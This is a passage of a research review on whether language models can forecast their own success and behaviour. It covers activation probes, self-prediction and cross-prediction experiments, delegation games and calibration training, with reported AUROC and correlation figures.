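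The researchers also report that AUROC for predicting success on mathematics, averaged over three benchmarks, fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. On MATH, by far the largest benchmark, it didn't fall (0.85 and 0.86). Most of the decline came from a 2025 competition with 30 problems, of which GPT-OSS failed only two at high effort. The competition problems in the table are better evidence because the test set has nearly 3,000 of them, and AUROC on those fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

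GPT-OSS wrote longer chains of thought for problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so the length of its reasoning is a poor predictor of whether it will fail.

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) had earlier reached a similar conclusion from 60 models. Its best probes correlated at 0.88 with human difficulty on the same kind of competition problems, but only at 0.58 with difficulty scores based on how often language models solved the problems in GSM8K. That comparison was weaker because the two scores came from different sets of problems. The second score also measured difficulty for language models as a group, not for the specific model being probed.

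Lugoloobi and Russell also followed one small model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, as further training raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 65% to 76%. Its activations still represented how hard problems are for people well, but in many layers they became worse at predicting which problems are hard for language models. This may be because the difficulty scores for language models came from a 2023 and 2024 leaderboard and described this model less well as it improved.

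Probes can be useful even if models have no private self-knowledge. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues used one probe per model to choose which of five models or effort levels should solve each problem. They picked the one with the highest *p* − *λc*, where *p* is the predicted chance of success, *c* is the cost and *λ* is the weight on cost. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort at about 70% lower cost. The method works only with models whose activations the user can read, which excludes most commercial ones.

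### Programming and longer tasks

Ashuach and colleagues left out programming, so there is no comparable test for the agent with the login bug. On short coding tasks, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.91 for a small Qwen model and 0.71 for GPT-OSS at low effort. Word frequencies alone reached 0.86 and 0.66, so most of what the probes could predict was predictable from the wording of the task.

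Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained probes on the activations of two models as they worked through software repairs. The probes predicted whether the current code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. They also predicted the results of edits the agent hadn't made yet, and did better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. But partway through a repair, the agent has read files and perhaps seen test results, which an observer can read too. Training a probe on a different model that reads the same log would show how much of the predictive information is specific to the agent's activations.

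*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty. It also reports that they still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones on the same question, where difficulty doesn't vary. Such a signal couldn't help with a forecast made before work starts, because it reflects how a particular attempt is going.

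### Do models act on the signal?

A model might use information in its activations to make decisions even if it can't state that information accurately. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions they could decline. They computed the average difference between Gemma 3 27B's activations when it was confident and when it was not, then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed new questions. Internal confidence affected the decision, since the model declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence most and 7.0% when they raised it most.

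How well confidence predicts correctness varies between models. GPT-4o's output probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but it was poor at choosing which questions to decline. It declined 57% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. Gemma's output probabilities predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.62, and its activations just before the answer did about the same, at 0.59. Those activations contained more information about the model's confidence than either its stated confidence or its output probabilities, but the extra information didn't help to predict correctness. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models decide whether to decline based on their confidence, not on privileged access to the right answer.

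#### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts tests that psychologists use on animals, so it doesn't ask models for their confidence. In its Delegate Game, a model sees 50 earlier questions and whether a simulated teammate answered each one correctly. The model then answers each new question or leaves it to the teammate, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible. A model that can tell which questions it will get wrong should delegate those.

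Ackerman tested 17 models on scientific reasoning questions and factual ones, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Before the game, each model had answered the same questions without a teammate. He calculated the partial correlation between those earlier results and the models' decisions to answer in the game, controlling for surface cues such as the question's topic, length, share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For models that reveal their output probabilities, he also controlled for the models' own estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

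Many models had a significant partial correlation on at least some questions, but the highest was 0.3. Newer models tended to do better. Using the uncertainty in a model's earlier output probabilities instead of its earlier results raised the maximum to nearly 0.5, perhaps because the models can detect their own uncertainty better than their mistakes.

The models also relied on misleading cues, which made up nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted a decision. Several models, for instance, delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models often answered questions themselves when the teammate was more accurate. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what its better member would have scored alone, by 5 percentage points on the science questions and 9 on the factual ones.

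A model might choose to answer simply because it generated a possible answer and favored that response over delegating. To test this, Ackerman ran a version in which the model first had to say only whether it would answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained. However, he didn't control for other models' results, so the remaining correlation may include difficulty shared across models that his list of cues missed, and it doesn't meet the standard that Ashuach and colleagues set for their probes.

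#### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. He showed a model a question it had answered before, said that its answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one without revealing the original. A model that can predict its original answer can avoid repeating it. In a control version, he told the model only that its response had been "lost in transmission". He measured how much more often the model changed its answer in the game than in the control.

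Most models changed their answers more often in the game, but at best only about half as much as they should have. They could have managed this in other ways, so Ackerman checked for three:

- A model that picks at random would do no better than chance on questions it had first got wrong.
- A model that picks an implausible option wouldn't favour its original second choice.
- A model that adds random noise to its decision would have less certain output probabilities.

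Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of these explanations could account for. Even those results are limited evidence of self-knowledge, because models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. If a model were working out its first answer and avoiding it, it should have done so most easily when it was sure of that answer. A model that can predict its own answer also may not know whether that answer is right.

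### Why facts and mathematics might differ

Probe results suggest that models differ in which facts they have stored, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem is visible in the problem itself. A question about a minor actor doesn't show which of two models was trained on his biography, but their activations might. The number of steps an equation needs is the same for every model. The advantage on factual questions grows in later layers, which fits this explanation, as do the components in Gemma 2 that respond to names the model recognises.

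Ackerman's findings fit this less well, because models in the Delegate Game were no better at judging their factual knowledge than at judging their reasoning. But his measure probably mixes difficulty shared across models with anything specific to the model, so it could miss a small difference in the model-specific part. The models may also have a signal for stored facts but not use it when they decide whether to delegate.

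Answer length could also explain the difference. Ashuach and colleagues allowed at most 32 tokens for a factual answer and 2,048 for a mathematical one. If a model fails a problem because of a slip partway through its answer, its activations at the end of the question may contain no sign of it. Mathematics would then show no advantage even if models differed greatly in mathematical ability.

Researchers could separate these explanations by testing facts that take several steps to work out and calculations that take only one. They could also teach two copies of a model different invented facts and different mathematical methods, then see whether each copy's own activations predict where it will succeed. If the advantage appeared for both facts and methods, it would depend on whether models have learned different things rather than on the subject. Ashuach and colleagues suggest altering activations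 along the direction that predicts success to see whether the answers become more or less accurate.

A coding agent combines both cases. Its success may depend on whether it remembers an obscure software library, which would give a probe on its own activations an advantage over a probe on another model's. It may also depend on hundreds of later steps, about which the activations at the start would hold little information. Researchers could test which matters more by repeating the disagreement test on software repairs, with one probe on the agent and another on a different model that reads the same bug report.

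## Can a model predict its own behaviour better than an observer can?

A model can often predict its own short answers better than an observer can. After training, several models predicted features of their own short answers much better than other models trained on the same examples did. For longer outputs, the advantage has usually been small or absent. These results are part of a wider debate about whether language models can introspect. Researchers in that debate mostly test predictions of what a model will do, not of whether it will succeed.

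### Predicting the second letter

Much of this debate refers to an experiment by Binder et al., first released in October 2024. They gave a model a short prompt, such as the opening of a Wikipedia sentence, and recorded its response. In a separate conversation, they asked the model what the second character of its response would be if it received that prompt. They also asked it to predict whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

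Before being trained on their own behaviour, models predicted it about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder et al. then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. For the cross-prediction test, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

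| Model being predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could, so a difference in general skill can't explain the gap. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

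The trained models' forecasts also reflected how likely they were to give other answers, although they had been trained only on their most likely answer. When Llama continued lists of animals, the average gap between its forecast and actual frequencies was 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 after cross-training and 23.0 without training.

In another experiment, Binder et al. trained the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself to imitate 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had memorised a description of itself, its forecasts should have matched the old behaviour better.

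*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar effect. Models trained on a fixed set of explanations came to describe their own current behaviour better than they described the original model's. In a controlled version with Qwen3-8B, this happened only when at least about 70% of the training explanations matched the model's behaviour at that moment.

### Is the model just answering the question?

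A sceptic can accept these results and still deny that they show self-knowledge. If a model is asked what the second letter of its answer to "Near the summits of Mount…" would be, it can ignore the hypothetical framing, complete the phrase with "Fuji" and report the "u". It will predict itself better than another model can, because its forecast and its answer come from the same computation. Similarly, a calculator that cuts off long decimals matches its own last digit more often than a calculator that rounds them does, without any introspection.

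Binder et al. themselves propose almost the same mechanism, which they call self-simulation. The model works out internally what it would say, then computes a property of that answer. They count this as introspection because the result depends on the model and can't be derived from its training examples. Untrained models do poorly, which shows that self-simulation isn't automatic, but the training may simply teach a model to treat the hypothetical question as an ordinary one.

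Self-simulation would explain why a model's forecasts change when its behaviour does, since the altered model runs the altered computation. It would also explain where the method fails, since a model can't work out a whole film review internally before it writes the first word. Even trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a review they would write, the name of the main character in their story or the length of their response.

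The objection matters more for claims about self-awareness than for the value of the forecast. Llama's forecast gives new information to an outsider who has only a record of Llama's behaviour, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting that behaviour did not rise above about 35% even with thousands more examples. The forecast is just as useful to her however Llama arrived at it.

The more serious problem is that an observer could just run the model. Producing one word takes about as little computation as forecasting its second letter, and Binder et al. acknowledge that this leaves their tasks without practical use. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided in different circumstances, so the researchers let them put the altered prompt to a fresh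 copy of themselves and read the actual decision. A forecast saves effort only when the behaviour takes much longer to produce than the forecast, and Binder et al.'s trained models did badly on such behaviour.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible exception. The researchers had GPT-5.2 reason about ethical dilemmas ten times each and recorded its choices. Then they asked it to predict its choice without reasoning. These predictions were closer to its considered choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were, which suggests that a model can sometimes anticipate the result of a longer computation. However, asking for a prediction may only have made GPT-5.2 less confident. The researchers' measure penalises confident errors heavily, so more cautious probabilities could score better without any foresight.

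Naphade and colleagues also found that, across four kinds of task, untrained models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). This differs from the earlier experiment, in which untrained models did poorly, but Naphade and colleagues didn't adjust for how similar the models were to one another.

### An observer that closely resembles the model

A model resembles itself more than any other model does. If a model predicts other models better the more they resemble it, it will predict itself best even if it has no special access to itself.

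Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models that had no training in self-prediction. Some were near-twins, trained in the same way from different random starting points. For pairs of similar sentences, of which only one was grammatical, they measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigns to text:

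Δ = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2).

They also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. They then correlated these measurements with the model's own values of Δ and with those of every other model.

The more alike two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities. After the researchers accounted for this similarity, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than expected. Both replies and probabilities usually favoured the grammatical sentence, so the models had understood the question.

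This control may be too strict for some purposes. Near-twins probably have the same knowledge and the same gaps. If one had detailed knowledge of itself, its replies would fit its twin's probabilities too, and the test would count this match as similarity. Its replies could still give most users new information, since they have no near-twin to consult. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. But it denies that the experiments show any explicit awareness of the model's own processing.

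In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that models had a large advantage in explaining themselves, with signs that it depends on similarity between the explaining model and the one explained. They trained several models to describe what individual features in Llama 3.1 8B's activations respond to. Llama 3 8B, a close relative, did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, while Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse.

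They also found a large advantage on multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A". A model had to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. After training on this task, Qwen3-8B was completely right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a similarly trained Llama 3.1 8B. Without the training, Qwen3-8B's score was 8.9%. The answer was a single letter, so Qwen3-8B could have succeeded by answering the question internally as if the hint weren't there.

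### Longer and more natural behaviour

*Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, compares the same two models on behaviour found mostly in real conversations, and reports no advantage for either. An AI investigator looks for surprising responses and edits the prompt to find their cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that generates random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because the parameters were called "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

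Each experiment measured whether an edit changed a model's behaviour. The researchers counted a shift of at least 50 percentage points in the behaviour's rate as a change, and a shift of 15 points or less as no change. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about whether an edit would change their own behaviour or each other's. Each model, when trained on the other's behaviour, predicted it as well as the other model predicted its own.

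Claude Opus 4.8, an outside observer, saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, with no training examples, yet its AUROC was within 0.03 of those of two Qwen models trained to predict themselves. Giving Opus three tools for reading a model's activations didn't improve its predictions. But the questions may have favoured outsiders, because the researchers removed cases where behaviour changed for no apparent reason, such as a story's hero becoming Anna instead of Sarah after a small edit. Only the model itself might be able to predict such changes. The researchers report that restoring the removed cases didn't change their main conclusions.

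The contrast with the hint experiment is informative because both studies used the same two models. In the hint experiment, a model could compute the one-letter answer while reading the question, but in the later study it had to judge how often something would happen across many full-length responses. The studies also differ in their questions and training, so response length may not fully explain the contrast.

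Binder et al. had already found one behaviour where self-prediction gave no advantage, even though the answers were short. They trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama's tendency to change its answer evidently followed a pattern that GPT-4o could learn from examples. Blandfort and Pawar's study of nine evaluations is consistent with this result, since their outside analyst interpreted a model's record better than the model did.

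### Do a model's explanations help others predict it?

Instead of asking for a forecast, an observer can ask a model to explain one decision and use the explanation to predict the next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026, tests this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most of the cases are descriptions of people, such as a patient who may have heart disease. A predictor sees the model's decision on one case and has to say what it will decide on another that differs in one or two details. The paper's measure is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes,

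(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀),

where *a*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ its accuracy with it. The models' explanations removed between 11% and 37% of errors.

The researchers tested for private self-knowledge by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. In all five families tested, the model's own explanation removed a larger share of predictors' errors than the replacement did. The difference ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. Predictors were wrong in about a third of cases without an explanation, so using the model's own explanation instead of the replacement gave about one more correct prediction per hundred.

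Some of this advantage may come from the hidden reasoning that a model can consult when it explains itself, but that can't explain Gemma 3's advantage, since Gemma 3 doesn't reason before answering. A more basic limitation is that the substitute explanations described why another model had made the same decision. No outsider studied the target model's past decisions and tried to explain them. The comparison therefore shows that explanations contain information specific to a model, but not that only the model could supply it.

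Explanations can also make predictions worse. Depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 6% to 15% of cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men.

### Reports about settings and internal states

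Some negative results concern properties that a model may have no way of detecting, such as its sampling temperature. In August 2025, Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to judge their own temperature from sentences they had just written. The researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game).

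The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Even when Song and colleagues kept only clearly high and clearly low temperatures, the models did no better than chance or than other models judging the same sentences. This is weak evidence about self-knowledge in general, because the software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, and the model can infer it only from the resulting words. Its ability to answer a question, by contrast, depends on what it has learned.

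*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh et al., May 2026) tested whether Llama models could predict labels computed from their own activations. Classifiers given only the input words predicted these labels at least as well as the models did. With scrambled labels, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported correctly that researchers had altered their activations. But they also reported interference when a prompt had merely told them they were obsessed with something. Even when given a separate option for that case, they couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The models seem to have detected something odd but not its source.

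*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for stable preferences. Models that had learned through training how much weight to give different attributes when making a choice could state those weights. Singh and colleagues note that the weights were random, so a model couldn't guess them from general knowledge, but it may have been recalling a stored fact about itself. An observer could also estimate the weights from enough of the model's past choices. The model's report therefore adds much less for someone with a good record of those choices than for someone who has read only the question.

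### From behaviour to success

Little of the advantage on short answers seems to carry over to forecasts of success. Xiao and colleagues used the same cross-training design to predict whether answers would be correct, and found that self-prediction raised the AUROC by only about 0.01. Binder et al. chose prompts on which models respond differently, such as continuing a list of animals. Correct answers don't differ in this way, so if Llama and GPT-4o both know the capital of Chile, each can predict the other's success from its own. Binder et al. cite only one earlier cross-prediction test of success, published by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, which had mixed but generally positive results with models at about the level of GPT-3.

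Success also depends on facts outside the model. Once a model has internally completed a phrase with "Fuji", it can work out the second letter, but it needs more information to judge whether "Fuji" is right. Binder et al. suggest that it could report the probability it gives its answer as its confidence, such as 80% for "Fuji". This forecast is only as good as the probability behind it, so a model that gives a wrong answer a high probability would simulate that answer and forecast success. Kumaran et al. found that these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well for GPT-4o but poorly for Gemma 3 27B.

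If the advantage comes from self-simulation, it should improve forecasts of success most on questions with short answers that some models know and others don't. In line with this, Ashuach and colleagues found that probes gained a small advantage from using a model's own activations on factual questions and none on mathematics. An agent facing the login bug is in a much worse position, because whether the patch works depends on many later steps that the agent can't simulate before it starts. It may well predict which file it will open first better than another model could, but the user can see that within seconds.

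## Can training teach a model to forecast its own success?

Training makes models much better at forecasting their success on tasks like the ones they trained on. Some of the improvement carries over to new kinds of task, though models' rankings of tasks usually carry over better than their probabilities. It is less clear that trained models gain private self-knowledge, because training could improve a forecast in three ways.

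The model might memorise which kinds of task it tends to fail, as an outsider could from a log. That should help only on tasks close to the training ones. It might instead learn what makes tasks hard for language models in general. This would help on new subjects too, but its forecasts would predict another model's results about as well. Or it might learn to read its own state, such as whether it has stored a fact or how strongly it favours one answer. Its forecasts would then predict its own results better than another model's, even on new subjects. Only this last ability would be private self-knowledge, since a user can get the model's record from a good log and a sense of difficulty from any capable model.

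### From trivia to other tasks

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to give the probability that they knew the answer to a question. They had each model answer trivia questions 30 times each, then trained it to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. They also trained a version on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and writing Python functions. Neither version trained on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. These are the results for the largest model:

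| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

The model trained on trivia was well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks it still ranked questions better than chance, but its probabilities were often far off, and mostly too low. It ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its Brier score there was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, its Brier score was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. More varied training helped on GSM8K, but the model went from underconfident to overconfident.

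Training taught the model more than which topics it does well or badly on. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it forecast an 18% chance of answering correctly. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the forecast rose to 78%, although the model had trained only on questions without articles. But any reader would expect the article to help, so the rise is evidence that the model can judge how hard a question is, not that it has information about itself that an outside reader lacks.

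To test for self-knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. They looked at 1,476 trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Each model's average forecast was higher on the questions it got right. A averaged 46% on those and 41% on the rest, while B averaged 48% and 41%. But each model had trained on its own results and could have learned from them which topics it was good at.

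The researchers then trained each model on the other's results as well. B predicted its own success better than A did (an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846), while both predicted A's success equally well. The average advantage of self-prediction was 0.013. Xiao and colleagues found almost the same advantage, 0.012, in much larger models four years later.

### Learning when to hand a question over

Yang and colleagues trained models to choose between solving a question and delegating it. They labeled the training questions by having each model attempt every one five times. A model counted as able to solve a mathematics problem if at least one attempt was correct, but multiple-choice science questions required at least three correct attempts because a model can guess the right option.

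Their most successful method was reinforcement learning. The model wrote a short analysis and a decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. At first the Qwen3 models learned very little, because this kind of training relies on differences in reward between a model's tries at the same question. The models decided to solve nearly every question, so all 16 tries usually received the same reward. The researchers therefore started the training with questions on which the model's decisions varied.

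The main score, macro F1, averages how accurately a model identifies the questions it should solve and those it should delegate. Random decisions in the right proportions score about 0.5. Training raised the score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 0.53 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 0.46 to 0.67 on science. The same model did much worse when trained to imitate the correct labels directly, and it kept only about a tenth of its original accuracy in mathematics, an extreme case of training changing the behaviour being predicted.

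Much of the improvement in mathematics came from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the decisions within each benchmark, the scores fell by only 3 to 10 percentage points.

The models might have been solving the problems in their analysis before deciding, as reasoning models did when Moran and Whiting asked them for forecasts. To see how much the analysis mattered, Yang and colleagues asked for the decision first. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's score stayed at 0.80 on mathematics, and scores on science fell by no more than 5 points, so the decisions don't depend mainly on trying to solve the problems first.

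The model's decisions about what to delegate are useful whatever their source. A model with 4 billion parameters answered 69% of the 490 mathematics questions correctly by itself. When it chose 73 of them to send to a much larger model, the pair answered 80% correctly. Sending 73 questions chosen at random gave 72%.

### Is one comparison model enough?

Yang and colleagues then gave 722 programming problems to models they had trained only on mathematics or science. These models had no programming results to memorise, so the test can show whether they learned something more general. The researchers compared each model's decisions with its own success rates and with those of an unrelated model, OLMoE.

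| Model | Trained on | Correlation with own success, controlling for OLMoE's | Correlation with OLMoE's success, controlling for own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The model's decisions about which problems to delegate matched its own success much better than they matched OLMoE's. They also scored 5 to 6 points higher in macro F1 than a simple rule that delegates the same number of problems, choosing those OLMoE solved least often in 32 attempts, even though the model was given only the problem text.

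But a model with no self-knowledge could produce the same correlations if OLMoE's results are a poor measure of shared difficulty. Suppose Qwen's success rates correlate at 0.9 with how easy the problems are for language models in general, while OLMoE's correlate at only 0.6. Qwen's decisions correlate with it at 0.4 and depend on nothing else about Qwen. The partial correlations would then be 0.28 with Qwen's own success and 0.06 with OLMoE's, well within the range that Yang and colleagues found.

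Nobody knows whether OLMoE measures shared difficulty that badly, and one model isn't enough to rule it out. An average over many models, as in Blandfort and Pawar's study, would be a much better control, especially if it included other Qwen models.

When Yang and colleagues applied decisions trained for an 8-billion-parameter model to the 1.7-billion-parameter one, the smaller model took on too many questions by 11 percentage points. With its own decisions, it was off by only 0.3 points. This shows that each model had learned roughly how often it succeeds, which its track record already includes. The programming results rule out a memorised record of programming problems, but a better sense of difficulty would explain them as well as a reading of the model's own state would.

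### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency on new ones

Yax and colleagues examined what the training had taught. They had ten open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without writing out their reasoning. They measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it assigned to the correct option. For each model, they trained an attachment to predict that probability and tested it on topics left out of the training.

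The correlation between the models' forecasts and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the models stated their confidence as a percentage before training, while the later forecasts came directly from the attachment.

The forecasts followed accuracy on some questions and consistency on others. Consistency measures how strongly a model favours one option, right or wrong:

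consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities and *M* is the number of options. It is 0 if the model finds all the options equally likely and 1 if it always picks the same one.

On arithmetic, one Qwen model's forecasts correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, they correlated 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training had included addition with one-digit numbers and multiplication by two-digit ones. The medical test covered different subjects from the training, such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their forecasts also switched to tracking consistency. Across more than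 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the forecasts followed consistency instead of accuracy.

Consistency predicts accuracy well where a model is usually right, but not where it confidently repeats the same error. Suppose a model has to choose Australia's capital from four cities and gives Sydney a probability of 97% and the others, including Canberra, 1% each. Its accuracy is 1% and its consistency is 0.88. If it had given Canberra the 97%, its accuracy would be 97% and its consistency still 0.88. A forecast based on consistency would be high in both cases. The researchers found this pattern in the medical questions, where forecasts were far too high on many that the model reliably got wrong. The Qwen model never forecast an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its real accuracy was often lower.

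More training of the same kind may not fix this. A model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and Yax and colleagues argue that both may then produce the same internal signal. An outsider's log of past answers can reveal such errors because someone has marked them wrong. The log is therefore most useful on the questions where the model's internal signal is unreliable.

The study supports two of the three explanations. On familiar questions, the models had learned their track record, which the researchers compare to an observer learning from examples. On unfamiliar questions, they seem to have used information from their own internal state. The consistency signal remained when the researchers took the forecast from the middle of the network instead of the end, so the attachment wasn't simply copying the final output probabilities.

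This is the clearest evidence here that training can teach a model to detect something about itself, but it doesn't show that the information is private to the model, because different models may give inconsistent answers to the same questions. An outsider could also measure consistency easily by asking for the one-letter answer several times.

### Training on many questions about behaviour

Leading models also fail to foresee errors that a misleading prompt consistently causes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school mathematics problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted that the statement wouldn't change their answer.

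Zeng and colleagues test models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, such as how likely a model is to answer a question correctly and whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer. They subtract the score a model could get by always giving its average rate or most common answer, so a model that knows only its base rate scores zero.

Reinforcement learning on a mixture of these questions improved the overall score of three open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. Reinforcement learning on one kind of question often helped with other kinds, but training on fixed examples of correct answers did not do so reliably. The overall score combines all the kinds of question, so its improvement is only weak evidence that the models got better at forecasting their own success.

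The researchers also tested whether trained models predict themselves better than other models predict them, using questions about how often an edit would change an answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each had an advantage over the other in predicting itself. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depended at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on whether it was predicting itself. This suggests that trained models draw on a better general understanding of how models behave, rather than reading their own state.

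### Agents that state their confidence at every step

An agent's forecast can be right because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because of how many steps the agent has taken. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so an attempt that has already taken many steps is more likely to fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) separates these reasons.

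The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. With every action, it stated its confidence *c* that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward for this number was

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²,

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. The agent therefore earns most by stating its true chance.

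Hathidara first trained the agent on recorded attempts in three simulated environments. The AUROC of its forecasts rose from around chance to 0.68 for household chores (ALFWorld), 0.72 for text adventure games (TextWorld) and 0.85 for online shopping (WebShop). But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained agent on chores (0.79) and games (0.86), though worse on shopping (0.80).

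In a second experiment, the agent learned from its own attempts at the chores. It made several attempts per task, which allowed narrower comparisons. The table shows AUROCs over the first three steps, where the step number alone has no predictive value. The ranges cover four versions of the reward.

| What the AUROC compares | What it measures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
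| Any successful attempt with any failed one | Difficulty and progress together | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Average confidence on different tasks | Difficulty of the task | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Progress of this attempt | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

Training mainly helped the agent recognise which tasks it would fail. It didn't detectably help the agent tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, even when Hathidara compared attempts at the same step. That comparison could have missed a modest gain, because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training.

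The agent also learned to recognise hard tasks sooner. In one check before training, its most likely forecast at the first step was 50% on all 64 tasks. After training, its forecasts at that step had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. The agent had chosen its first action by then but hadn't seen the result, so this is close to a forecast made before starting.

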